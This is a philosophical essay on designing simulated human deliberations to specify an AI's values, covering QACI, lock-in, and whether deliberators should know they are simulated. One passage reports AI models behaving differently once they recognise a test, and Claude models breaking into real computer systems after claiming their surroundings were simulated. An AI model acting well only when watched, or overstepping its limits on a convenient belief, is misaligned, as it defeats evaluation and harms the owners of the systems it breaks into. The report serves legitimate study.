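These models assume that members want to reach a decision and are worse off when it is delayed. But simulated deliberators may enjoy their lives in the simulation, or fear that the designer will switch them off when they finish. Either motive would give them a reason to keep raising new questions.

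### No final end

If Nesov is right that reflection may never reach a conclusion, the designer could leave deliberation open and have the AI cautiously follow the latest stand-in for people's values.

An open-ended deliberation lets later deliberators correct earlier mistakes, but the AI still has to act in the meantime, and some of its actions will be irreversible. If it settles a distant galaxy in year 400, the majority in year 400 has made a final decision about that galaxy, even if the majority in year 500 disagrees. Leaving deliberation open therefore favours whoever is ahead when an opportunity is about to disappear, and anyone who controls the AI's schedule has some control over its values.

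The AI could postpone irreversible actions until support for them was high. In the random-walk example, though, waiting for 67% support and never rejecting the proposal gives it a 75% chance of adoption even when no arguments favour it. A better rule might require support to stay high for a long time, or let the AI act only after a group that hadn't taken part in the earlier debate had reached the same view.

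### What fits in a gigabyte

The deliberation's length matters less if nobody can remember most of it. In the narrative version of QACI, every Cindy starts from the same moment in her life with at most one gigabyte of notes and works for about a week, according to Leake. Leake and Persson warn in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* that the narrative explanation is not entirely up to date, but their mathematics also places each question at one fixed point in Cindy's past.

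A gigabyte holds about a billion characters, or roughly 170 million words. If Cindy reads 250 words a minute for 12 hours a day, she gets through about 1.3 million words in a week, which is less than 1% of the file. The week is therefore a tighter limit than the gigabyte. She has to rely on summaries and an index, and whichever earlier Cindy wrote the first page strongly influences what she reads next.

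Anything that a person can write down and check quickly survives this process well, such as a proof or a list of failed ideas with the reasons they failed. Cindy's answer is a mathematical expression, and the next Cindy can receive its result, so the answer can include calculations that would take far longer than a week. Leake describes this as giving her a mathematical oracle.

Written notes preserve skills poorly. Cindy can read in a note that a certain style of argument usually hides a mistake, but she may need years of practice to spot the mistake herself. A nurse who has cared for dying patients for a decade may notice fear that a visitor would miss. The nurse can write down what she learned about fear, but her readers won't acquire her ability to notice it. They can trust her report, or start learning for themselves and lose their progress at the end of the week.

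The memory limit therefore affects which moral views can win. The principle that everyone counts equally fits in a sentence that every Cindy can read, but a trained sense of when that principle gives the wrong answer is much harder to pass on. A designer who chose a week and a gigabyte for technical reasons would give an advantage to views that people can state briefly.

A longer interval would help Cindy develop her judgment, but someone else would have more time to build a dangerous AI and use it to tamper with her answer. Leake lists protection against this among the plan's unsolved problems. One commenter suggested that a community of researchers working for six months would be more likely to succeed than one person working for a few hours, but would make some other risks worse.

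Forgetting also helps because no simulated Cindy is ever more than about a week older than the real one, so she can't gradually become someone the real Cindy wouldn't trust. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) suggests similar resets for institutions that want to keep their values from drifting. When such an institution faces a new or important decision, it could start a fresh copy of an AI or an emulated person with the original values and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also inform several copies in different ways and let them discuss the answer. However, a reset removes moral growth along with drift.

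### Redundant chains of notes

The chain also has to keep working when something goes wrong. Leake suggests that, besides filtering out garbled replies, Cindy could arrange the intervals in a huge branching network instead of a single line. If one Cindy fails to return anything coherent, the Cindys after her will notice and work from the other answers.

This works well for accidents such as a truck hitting one Cindy. If each Cindy has a 1% chance of an accident, a single line of 1,000 Cindys has almost no chance of reaching the end intact. If every stage has three Cindys and their accidents are independent, the chance that all three fail at a given stage is one in a million, so the network has a 99.9% chance of getting through 1,000 stages.

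The calculation doesn't apply to bad ideas, because an argument that fools one copy of Cindy will probably fool all three. Leake has conceded that strange ideas might take over the network, and answers only that this seems unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising. Giving the Cindys different notes would provide some protection, as long as at least one set leaves out the misleading argument.

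### What finality adds

People can usually reverse a bad decision. A parliament can repeal a law, and a new generation can reject its parents' morals, but an AI with a permanent goal could prevent both. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that human-level AI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values without errors in copying, and to build institutions that pursue those values for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions. It defines lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely than before. This definition covers both a rash decision to make today's best guess permanent and the settled view of a thoughtful society that would still listen to a new argument. The difference matters to a designer because only the thoughtful society can correct its mistakes.

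Leake's dialogue includes a reply to people who don't want their present values locked in. The reply is that a reasonable person would ask the AI for a world in which people can reflect on their values and philosophy can continue, not one in which everyone has to watch the most popular television show of 2023. She would want that request locked in so that nobody could later decide to make everyone suffer. This is a good reason to keep specific opinions out of the verdict. But someone would still have to specify what counts as reflection, and every later group could then have to follow the first group's views about information, voting and stopping.

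The philosopher William MacAskill defends a similar aim for society as a whole in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026). He proposes "viatopia", an intermediate state that puts society on track for an excellent future without deciding in advance what that future is. He compares it to educating a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do with her life. His provisional list of features includes a wide variety of futures that remain possible, a very low risk of catastrophe, and deliberation in which better arguments win out over time. Viatopia could take the form of the "long reflection", an earlier idea that he and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted. MacAskill now thinks the reflection might not need much calendar time, because superintelligence could do so much thinking so quickly.

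In reply, Wei Dai points out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thinks agreement would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough that everyone accepted it. Another commenter asks why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's education example partly answers this, since parents can recognize a useful education without knowing which career it will lead to, though they still disagree about whether it should include religion.

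Options also need active protection to stay open. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the probability is 63% after 1,000 years and more than 99.99% after 10,000. MacAskill therefore wants viatopia's structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which means some arrangements must be nearly permanent for the rest to stay open.

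A designer could let different parts of the verdict become final at different times. The deliberators might permanently ban torture in the first century and leave population ethics open for much longer. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a gradual process in which people first make their society safe and then become more confident in their values over hundreds of years. A gradual process avoids one rushed decision, but there may be no clear moment when a provisional view becomes permanent, and so no obvious time to object.

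## Whether deliberators know they are simulated

The designer also has to decide whether to tell the deliberators that they are simulated, say nothing, or deceive them. She must also decide whether to disclose what their verdict will do, and she could reveal one fact without the other. For instance, she could tell them that they sit on a committee that will guide an AI while letting them believe that the committee meets in Geneva.

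In some proposals, the deliberator can hardly avoid knowing that she is simulated. Leake's QACI works only if Cindy understands the scheme, because she has to read the gigabyte on her screen as a message and write a reply that another Cindy can use. She can also work out that she is not the original, because the original's file is random noise, which would practically never spell out "what should the utility function be?" The person in Christiano's proposal would learn that she is simulated from her computer, since no real computer has unlimited speed. She also needs to know this to do her job, which is to watch a simulation of the AI and set the number it tries to maximize.

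### What the knowledge could change

In the discussion of his 2012 proposal, Christiano remarked that his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change if he found himself in a clearly hypothetical situation. Someone who had thought of simulated people as clever software may well think differently after discovering that she is simulated herself.

Whether deliberators know they are simulated could greatly change the verdict. Suppose 10 billion people live outside the simulation, and the AI could use their resources to run a trillion simulated people. If the deliberators count everyone equally, the interests of simulated people outweigh everybody else's by 100 to 1. Another participant in the discussion worried that an AI would then neglect people with bodies, but also disliked giving anyone less weight because they live in a machine.

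When deliberators who know they are simulated say that simulated people can feel pain, it is hard to say whether they have learned something or are favoring their own interests. A deliberator who feels pain knows that simulated people can feel it. But an accurate emulation of a person's brain would report pain whenever that person would, whether or not the emulation felt any. Her testimony therefore gives the people who were emulated no new evidence, even if she is right.

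Sympathy would also limit what the deliberators are willing to do. Christiano suggested that they might find colleagues by simulating worlds like Earth. A commenter objected that no moral person would do this, because the search would create worlds full of suffering.

Deliberators may also resent the designer for putting them in a simulation, particularly if the designer asked only the originals for permission. A resentful group might forbid the AI from ever creating minds for its own purposes. That rule could be wise, and the designer couldn't tell from it alone whether the group acted out of spite or experience.

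It is easier to predict that deliberators will fear the end of the simulation. One commenter pointed out that a person whose simulation stops when she answers may think mainly about her approaching death. In the discussion of QACI, a commenter suggested that the AI could save the simulated deliberators on disk and let them live in the world they helped to design, and Leake agreed. Promising this would calm them, but it would also give them a stake in the outcome, since deliberators who expect to move in will want a world that suits simulated people. The designer could weaken that motive by reserving a home for them in advance, whatever they decide.

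Deliberators who know that an AI will carry out their verdict know they have more power than any ruler has had. This knowledge would make some people more careful. Others might become grandiose, or try to avoid the responsibility, for example by leaving the default in place.

Gloor's worry that deliberators lose their sense of urgency when the outside world is paused applies only if they know about the pause. Even if the outside world keeps going, a simulation might fit a thousand years into five hours, so a century spent checking one argument would take half an hour outside. That gives the deliberators a good reason for patience that the originals, who live at ordinary speed, don't have.

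### Saying nothing

Deliberators will form beliefs about whether they are simulated even if the designer tells them nothing. An emulated person who agreed to a brain scan remembers going to the clinic, and will start guessing as soon as she wakes up. The designer could delete that memory, but that would go further than withholding information.

Suppose the designer doesn't tell deliberators whether they are simulated. One deliberator thinks there is a 5% chance that she is in a simulation whose verdict will guide an AI, and that her answer would matter 1,000 times as much there as in an ordinary seminar. Weighted by probability, the simulation counts for 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 and the seminar for 0.95, so she will act much as if she had been told she was simulated. A colleague who also puts the chance at 5%, but who ignores unlikely possibilities, will act as if he were in a seminar. The verdict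 therefore depends partly on how deliberators handle small chances of huge stakes, which is one of the questions they may have to settle for the AI.

### Real and hypothetical choices

Psychologists have tested whether people choose differently when they believe something real is at stake. Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students one at a time into a laboratory with two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter told each student that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock after 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation.

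In the laboratory, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who read the description said they would. No mouse received a shock. Both groups would approve pressing the button by a simple majority, but only the laboratory group would under a three-quarters rule.

The students had also rated ten written dilemmas. Their ratings predicted answers to the hypothetical mouse question but did not significantly predict what students did in the laboratory. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant result in one group and not the other doesn't prove the groups differed, and when they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded in a reply that the study was far too small for that test.

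It is also unclear how far the students in the laboratory believed the dilemma was real. On average, they were 55% sure that no shock would be delivered. Bostyn et al. answer that most of them felt very uncomfortable, and that excluding the sceptics didn't change the results. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, think discomfort is weak evidence of belief. They also object that Bostyn et al. never asked students whether redirecting the shock to the single mouse was morally right, which matters here because a verdict consists of such judgments.

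The direction of the effect differs across other experiments. In an experiment by Colman and colleagues, participants could stop five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal instead. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave people £20 that they could spend on reducing painful shocks to someone else. They could keep whatever they didn't spend, multiplied at random by up to ten.

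| Experiment | What the figure measures | Hypothetical | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | Would redirect, or did redirect, the shock | 66% | 84% |
| Orphanage meals, British participants | Would redirect, or did redirect, the loss | 91% | 80% |
| Orphanage meals, Chinese participants | Would redirect, or did redirect, the loss | 73% | 49% |
| Money and shocks | Average amount kept, out of £20 | £1.53 | £12.52 |

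Among the Chinese participants, the difference would have reversed a majority vote. Bostyn and Roets reply that the meals were a gift from the experimenters, and that the children, who were on another continent, lost them weeks later. This distance makes the meals experiment more relevant to a simulated deliberation than the mouse experiment, because the verdict will also affect people the deliberators never see.

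A designer can't rely on intuition to predict the effect. When FeldmanHall and colleagues asked 88 other people what would happen, 74% expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real. Adding context to the hypothetical version, however, brought people's answers closer to what others had done.

Judgments about what someone ought to do can also change when a dilemma is staged rather than described. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, studied a game-show dilemma in which people's answers depended on whether the person involved was a player or a member of the audience. This effect reversed when the researchers staged the show instead of having people read about it.

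More recent studies find a stronger link between hypothetical and real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn and colleagues had 794 people decide whether two volunteers or one other volunteer would get a painful shock, and this time the shocks were real. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted these choices, although Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) had 301 people decide which other participants would lose a $1 bonus. The answers they had given to hypothetical trolley problems four to five years earlier significantly predicted their choices.

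About a third of the people in the shock experiment chose differently when they faced the choice again, mainly to share the pain more fairly. Some others wanted to leave it to fate to avoid responsibility for choosing the victim. Written dilemmas usually have no history, so deliberators who treat their cases as exercises may overlook fairness over time, which an AI that acts for centuries would need guidance on.

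*Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* found that setting a hospital dilemma in the pandemic made it seem more realistic to participants but did not change their moral responses. Their answers depended more on whether the sacrifice seemed likely to work. A designer should probably worry less about how realistic the simulation looks than about whether the deliberators believe their verdict will have any effect.

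### AI models that suspect a test

AI models can also recognize when they are being tested, and this can improve their behaviour. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this recognition than the model before it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the 2025 model behaved unusually well once it recognized a test, and that in some cases it misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the recognition.

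Believing that nothing is real may have the opposite effect. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes Claude models that broke into real computer systems during exercises that their instructions presented as simulations. When the company recreated one incident, two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated.

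The stated belief may have been partly an excuse. One of the original models continued when researchers made its surroundings look more real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased. People can have the same bias, so deliberators who want to defend a drastic verdict might persuade themselves that nobody will carry it out.

### Keeping up a deception

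A designer can have a legitimate reason to deceive deliberators about being simulated. She may want the judgment the originals would reach in the ordinary world, without fear of the simulation ending or loyalty to other simulated people. Deception can also make a deliberator's self-interest serve the original. A deliberator who thinks she is the original and asks the AI to protect her family means the family outside the simulation, while one who knows she is simulated may mean her companions inside it.

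But false beliefs about the situation lead to other mistakes. Deliberators who think they are in a seminar may defend a bold position because they enjoy the argument. Others who know the verdict will guide an AI, but wrongly think a parliament can correct it later, may leave out safeguards a permanent verdict needs.

The lie also limits what the simulation can offer. Nobody can live for a thousand years, talk to a copy of herself or use an unlimited computer and still believe she works in an ordinary office. The designer would have to withhold these tools and shorten the deliberation, or edit people's memories whenever they became suspicious.

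Over a long deliberation, somebody will probably discover that they are simulated anyway. Suppose each of 100 deliberators independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of finding decisive evidence. Over 1,000 years, the expected number of discoveries is 10, and the chance that nobody makes one is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

Colman and colleagues cite research in which people remained suspicious for several months after experimenters deceived them. Deliberators who caught the designer in one lie would have reason to doubt her library, her AI adviser and her promise to act on the verdict. They might also keep the discovery to themselves. Colman and colleagues warn that a deception can fail without the experimenters realizing it, and a designer who didn't realize it would misread what the deliberators did afterwards.

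The more a verdict depends on a false premise, the less it can represent the views of the people being simulated. Deceived deliberators who condemn torture would probably condemn it in any setting. But if they recommend a risky experiment because they think a parliament can end it, they haven't recommended it for an AI that nobody can stop.

To find out which conclusions depend on the lie, the designer could reveal the truth before the verdict is final and ask the deliberators whether they stand by it. Bostyn and Roets similarly defend occasional deception in research if experimenters promptly explain it to each participant. But their students had believed the story for a few minutes, and people who have believed one for centuries may be too angry to answer calmly or too attached to their conclusions to reconsider them.

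Asking the originals for permission helps only a little. Patients in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking a placebo, but they know they are in a trial. A deliberator who remembered giving permission would likewise know about the simulation, and the deception would fail. If the designer removes that memory, the deliberator can no longer withdraw her consent.

### Whether the truth needs a defence

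Whether a designer tells deliberators they are simulated, says nothing or deceives them, they will form some belief about their situation, and that belief can affect the verdict. So no option seems neutral. The natural reply is that only a lie needs special justification. Nobody would ask why someone told Yudkowsky's Fred which box holds the diamond, and a designer who tells deliberators they are simulated is also just correcting their ignorance.

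The diamond is in box B for Fred and for any copy of him, so an informed copy's choice is a good guide to what Fred would want if he knew. But "I am simulated" is true of the deliberator and false of her original, who would not come to believe it no matter how much she learned. Disclosure therefore gives the deliberator a true belief that makes her less like the person she represents.

A defender of disclosure can answer that an original who understood the scheme would know that an AI will act on the verdict, so her copy should know it too. This is a strong case for telling deliberators what the AI will do with their verdict, but it doesn't settle whether to tell them they are simulated.

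The designer may not know whether it is true to tell deliberators that they are simulated. In Christiano's proposal and in QACI, the AI may predict the verdict without running the deliberation, in which case no simulated person would exist to be told. To be accurate, the designer would have to tell deliberators that they may be only part of a mathematical definition, and nobody knows how that would affect their ethics.

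A true notice also has to emphasize some facts over others. "This program will stop when you answer" and "billions of people are relying on you" can both be accurate, but they would put readers in very different moods.

The reply still gives a good reason to make disclosure the default, because deliberators can discuss and allow for the effects of being simulated only if they know they are. But disclosure still influences the verdict, so the designer should tell the originals how she expects that knowledge to change it.

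## Whether any environment is neutral and whether deliberators can correct it

Reading order, voting rules, stopping rules and disclosure all leave the designer with several defensible options, and different options can lead to different verdicts. This suggests a general argument that no environment is neutral:

1. Nobody can get a verdict without choosing an environment.
2. Some admissible environments return different verdicts.
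3. No reason that is free of values singles out one admissible environment.
4. Therefore, whoever chooses the environment loads values into the AI.

A designer can load values into an environment without intending to, so the argument doesn't imply bad faith. It also doesn't show that the choice matters much or that making it is wrong.

### Whether a designer can avoid choosing

A designer might try to avoid the choice by running every admissible environment and taking the most common verdict. In the earlier example, 20 of the 32 environments returned A (priority for the living) and 12 returned B (equal weight for everyone), so the AI would get A.

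But the count depends on how she divides up the environments. A won in 14 of the 16 that put poverty first and in 6 of the 16 that put future generations first. Suppose she notices that she could arrange the books about the future by date, by topic or by author without changing the result. If she counts each arrangement as a separate environment, she has three versions of each future-first environment and 64 environments in total. A wins in 14 + 18 = 32 of them, which is a tie. If she thinks of a fourth arrangement, B wins by 42 to 38. She could instead give each reading order half the total weight, but then she has to defend those weights.

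A designer can also hand over much of the choice of environment by leaving it to a founder, as Christiano does, or by borrowing an existing environment, as Leake does with Cindy's desk, but she would still have to pick the founder or the desk.

### Whether good environments would agree

Moral realists believe that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them. Many expect good environments to return the same values, just as mathematicians in different countries agree about prime numbers. If they are right, a 20 to 12 split among the 32 environments shows only that some of them are faulty or stop too soon.

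Not every realist has to expect different environments to return the same values. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, rejects the idea that ideal reflection supplies an authoritative standard of value. In the discussion that follows the essay, he separates two kinds of realism: one in which a person who reflects under ideal conditions always arrives at the true values, and one in which even perfect reflection could leave her wrong. If the second is right, environments might keep returning different values forever, but one of them would still be better because its results were more accurate.

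This gives realists an answer to the claim that only values can single out an environment, because they can choose the most accurate one. But they need a way to identify it without already knowing the true values. Carlsmith discusses the helpful suggestion of using whatever standards of reasoning work in subjects where people can check the answers, such as physics and statistics. A designer could give all 32 groups mathematical problems with known solutions and discard the environments whose groups do badly.

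This test is good for catching confusion, and it doesn't mention A or B. But several environments might get the same score, and people in the best one for mathematics might learn to trust simple principles over intuitions, which moral philosophers disagree about. Carlsmith also asks why someone who doubts that there are moral facts should accept the test. Methods that suit subjects with independent facts may not suit morality if there are no such facts about it.

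Wei Dai expects disagreement because people's views tend to diverge when nobody has an easy way to check them, as in politics and religion. A realist can reply that people form their political and religious views amid propaganda, war and family pressure, so these examples are weak evidence about how a calm deliberation lasting a thousand years would go. Carlsmith guesses that individual deliberators would be fairly sensitive to where they start. Nobody has run a long simulated deliberation, and the experiments on reading order and speaking order lasted only minutes or hours.

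Still, the argument against neutrality requires only that two admissible environments disagree on one important question, and it would be surprising if none did. They would probably agree on many others. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, and a verdict in favour of torture for fun seems about as unlikely. The argument therefore applies to only some parts of a verdict, perhaps to population ethics but not to cruelty.

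Agreement would not prove the deliberators right, either. Carlsmith worries that some idea might take over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions he took, and still be a mistake in some sense. Someone who thinks that ideal reflection makes things valuable has trouble even stating this worry, though a realist can make sense of it.

### Rawls's original position

Political philosophers have argued for half a century about whether a designed choice situation can be fair to everyone. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines people in an "original position", choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their class, their talents or their own idea of a good life. Since they can't advance that idea directly, they try to secure "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities and income, which Rawls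 thinks people want whatever else they want. Like the designer of a simulated deliberation, Rawls withholds information from the participants and sets their question, and he defends both choices as fair.

Thomas Nagel objected in a 1973 review, *Rawls on Justice*, that primary goods are not equally useful for every way of life. Liberty and money help someone who wants to follow her own path much more than someone who thinks people can live well only in a society that pursues a shared ideal. Suppose a member of a religious order believes that a good life requires everyone in the country to keep the same holy days. Behind the veil she doesn't know she believes this, so she votes for individual freedom like everybody else, and afterwards finds that the rules make her ideal almost impossible to achieve. The veil treats everyone identically, but it disadvantages her more than it does the individualist.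 Nagel concluded that the original position contains a liberal, individualistic conception of the good.

Rawls replied in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975) that his theory leaves room for religious communities and other close associations, as long as people join them freely. He also argued that we owe fairness to people, regarded as free and equal and able to revise their aims, and not to their conceptions of the good as such. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he distinguished neutral aims from neutral effects. He thought a just state should not set out to favour one permissible way of life over another, but that some would still do better under it than others, and that no society could prevent this.

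The reply is reasonable, but it defends the original position with the moral idea that people are free and equal. Someone who rejects this idea, or who puts God's law before it, has no reason to accept the veil. A designer can similarly say that she gave every deliberator an equal vote because they are equals, and that she did not aim at any verdict. She would then be presenting her choice as a choice of values, which would make her influence on the verdict open instead of hidden but would not show that the environment is neutral.

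### Why ideal conditions need a defence

David Enoch's point about the watch is part of a wider argument in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If people's responses make things valuable, then accuracy is no reason to improve those responses. Supporters of theories that base value on improved responses could answer that requiring people to be calm and informed stops foolish desires from determining what is valuable. Enoch finds this answer ad hoc because it repairs the theory's results without explaining why being calm and informed should matter.

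The problem applies not only to the library but also to food, rest and calm. A designer would normally defend these by saying that they help people think better. Carlsmith asks why a theory should trust what someone thinks when she is calm over what she thinks when she feels strong emotion. Anger can make people cruel, but it can also make them notice an injustice they would accept in a better mood.

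Carlsmith starts with Clippy, an imaginary robot with the instruction to maximize paperclips stored in one part of its program. Anyone can learn Clippy's values by reading that instruction. People have no such instruction in their heads, only a tangle of wants, habits and opinions. Idealization is supposed to turn that tangle into something as definite as Clippy's goal, so somebody has to choose which idealization to use.

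Full information is the most promising candidate for a neutral environment, but Carlsmith points out that knowing all the facts wouldn't show a person how to resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. People who propose a parliament of a person's copies rarely say how it would work, and seem to assume that it would use the best rules. Carlsmith doubts that anyone can identify those rules without making value judgments.

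A person's present attitudes might instead settle how she should reflect, so a designer could use the kind of reflection that each person already trusts. This is the most natural answer to Enoch, since the requirement of calm would then come from the person herself. But people are often torn about how to reflect. Telling them to use their favourite method is then like telling a committee that can't agree on a voting rule to choose one by voting under the best rule. Their answers might also depend on irrelevant things, such as the weather or what they had for breakfast. And someone who learns that her favourite method would make her give up her friends may decide that something is wrong with the method, which she could not do if her present trust in it settled the matter.

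The last candidate is what she would choose after reflecting well, but this is circular unless someone specifies what reflecting well involves. A procedure might approve itself, but Carlsmith writes that "self-ratification is too cheap". Anyone who can brainwash a person into loving paperclips can probably also make her grateful for it.

Adding checks doesn't settle how the deliberation should be designed. Carlsmith imagines being told that his values are whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. He wants to ask why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checking.

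These objections count against treating one procedure as the final authority, not against reflection itself. Carlsmith would still take the advice of many of his possible selves over his own current opinion. Christiano, in the same discussion, agrees that an idealized self's judgment is a useful guide to what is good but doesn't work as a definition. A designer can therefore defend her environment as a better guide than today's guesses, but she still has to say by what standard it is better, and that standard will contain values.

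### If some values have no definite answer

Some subjectivists, who think that a person's values depend on her own attitudes, can accept the whole argument without alarm. Carlsmith suggests that people's idealized values may be vague in the way that baldness is, and that the sensible response may be to tolerate the vagueness. If a person's values don't determine whether A or B is right, an AI that follows either one makes no mistake by her standards.

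This answer is convincing for one person making her own decision. Suppose a graduate can't choose between two careers because neither is better for her. She may as well take whichever offer comes first. That doesn't entitle a stranger to choose for her, and she could reasonably complain if the stranger owned shares in one of the employers. A designer fills in the vague parts of billions of people's values at once. Even if none of them could call the result an error, they may care a great deal about who filled in those parts and how.

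Carlsmith also concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and that no fact about what they would want under ideal conditions can bind them. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can refuse to follow that self, whatever procedure produced it. An original loses this option once their AI has permanently adopted such a self's verdict.

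Some environments are more partisan than others. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in answering the argument that whatever programmers do is equally selfish because it comes from themselves. He thinks a programmer who is trying not to be a jerk can still tell the difference between consulting humanity and putting herself in charge. A designer who gives everyone a vote and publishes her reading list still influences the verdict, but much less objectionably than one who stocks the library with her own books.

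### Nesov and Armstrong on repairing the process from inside

A biased environment would matter less if the deliberators could find the bias and remove it. Nesov and Armstrong disagreed about this in an online discussion of whether AI safety needs a theory of human values.

Armstrong listed ways indirect normativity could fail. The deliberators might choose a siren world, social pressure might go wrong, or the ideal surroundings might twist people in ways nobody can yet predict. He noted that people can discuss these failures from outside the process. If they can recognize that a deliberation has gone wrong, human values can't simply be whatever the deliberation returns.

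Nesov answered that the people inside can discuss the same failures. They could develop a theory of what goes wrong, quarantine part of the deliberation and study it from outside. He concluded that if people can fix a fault by noticing it in a running system, then anyone who predicts the fault has a reason to expect that it won't be there.

Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, because any problem can be left to wiser versions of ourselves. He had thought of some of the problems himself, but did not trust idealized people other than him to think of them too, and they might notice "too late, after they had already altered themselves". He also said that he wasn't special, so other people would find problems he had missed. A safe design would then need many different deliberators, but a larger group is more exposed to bad social dynamics, which someone would have to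 plan for in advance.

Another commenter proposed a middle position, that the designer might need to supply only a critical set of considerations, from which the deliberators could work out the rest. Armstrong agreed and said that a theory of human values would supply some of that set directly.

Nesov was not satisfied. He saw no clear difference between the present and the simulated future that would make it more important to solve a problem now. If people today are in a better position, he wrote, the reason for their advantage matters more than any particular solution they find.

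Armstrong wanted to settle questions about values early and leave technical problems to the simulated people. He argued that people understand the pressures they live under now much better than those their simulated selves would face, and that they share the values of their present selves more than those of possible future ones. The exchange ends with his remark that it would be a tragedy if our future selves had great influence but pernicious values.

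Nesov is right about many kinds of fault. If the voting software miscounts, or the library has lost half its books on animals, deliberators with plenty of time will probably notice and agree that it needs fixing. He is also right that listing today's worries is less useful than finding out why people today can see them. If the reason is that they live alongside many kinds of people, for example, a designer could try to preserve that variety.

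Armstrong's point about noticing too late is harder to answer, because more time doesn't help. Suppose that each year a group has a 1% chance of noticing a certain fault, and a 2% chance of changing so much that it no longer sees the fault as one. The chance that the group notices in time is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or about a third, whether it deliberates for a thousand years or a million. Having separate groups does help. If there are ten and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one notices in time is about 98%. But that group would have to persuade others who no longer see anything wrong, and groups that started with the same library may all miss the same fault.

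### How an environment shapes the standards people judge it by

Suppose an AI adviser that favors simple theories has helped one group for 300 years, and a member asks whether it has made everyone too fond of simplicity. The group compares the simple moral theories it holds with the complicated ones it rejected, finds the complicated ones full of exceptions that nobody can justify, and concludes that the adviser did a good job. A second group, whose adviser relied on intuitions, finds that simple theories recommend monstrous things in a few unusual cases, and concludes that its own adviser did a good job too. Both groups investigated honestly and thoroughly, but each used the standard it was trying to test.

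A group's earlier decisions add to the problem. Anicker (2023), in *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology*, argues that citizens' forums are a technology for shaping opinions, not just a passive means to good discussion, and that they can have unintended effects. He draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who studied formal procedures such as trials. Luhmann observed that every contribution becomes part of the procedure's history. Participants can reinterpret it within narrow limits but can't take it back, and they understand what is still undecided in light of what is already settled. They thus gradually commit themselves to opinions they held weakly or not at all when they arrived.

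Deliberators who have used one voting rule for 500 decisions would find it awkward to discover that the rule is unfair, because they would have to doubt all 500. They might tell themselves that it was fair enough at the time, and members who had built their careers on those decisions would have a particular reason to believe this.

Outside observers don't necessarily do better. Anicker notes that many researchers who study citizens' forums also campaign for them, and tend to judge a forum by the values its organizers built into it. They often infer from conditions such as balanced materials and trained moderators that people deliberated well, without examining what people said to one another. In most studies, the data can't show whether participants changed their minds because they learned something or gave in to the majority. A designer reviewing her own simulation could likewise report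 that the discussion was fair because she had arranged for it to be fair.

Correction is still possible. People sometimes turn against the institutions that raised them, and the best critics of strict sects are often former members. Deliberators whose environment trains them to look for counterexamples may find one to the environment's own methods. So a group's disapproval of its environment is fairly strong evidence that something is wrong, even though its approval is only weak evidence in the environment's favour.

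Christiano suggests moving in small steps, starting from people's existing judgment, with the deliberators at each step approving the next. This makes it harder to jump straight to values that only people who already hold them would approve. It works well for obvious improvements, such as removing the threat of war while people think. Christiano expects it to lose most of its usefulness after the first few steps, when only hard choices between kinds of reflection remain. He adds that even simple-looking steps involve values, because an early one can change the balance of power within a group or between one person's conflicting desires.

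### Metaphilosophical paternalism

An environment doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using. Wei Dai coined the phrase "metaphilosophical paternalism" for the question of how much outside help people need to work out their values, including correction of their errors and a sufficiently benign place to think. Possible answers range from trusting people to manage in almost any conditions to letting them decide nothing important until experts have built them a very protective environment.

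Dai used the scale to compare Christiano with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his account, MIRI thought people need a lot of support, and that providing it is hard but probably manageable. Christiano had gone from the comfortable room of his 2012 proposal to plans in which people live in a hostile world and must respond, often in a hurry, to possibly manipulative messages from superintelligent AIs. Dai was more pessimistic than either. He thought nobody understands how people make progress in philosophy, and that building something like coherent extrapolated volition would probably take decades of work even after someone found a promising approach. Another participant pointed out that Yudkowsky had become more optimistic about giving the first advanced AI limited tasks. Dai accepted the correction and said he might disagree with MIRI less than he had thought.

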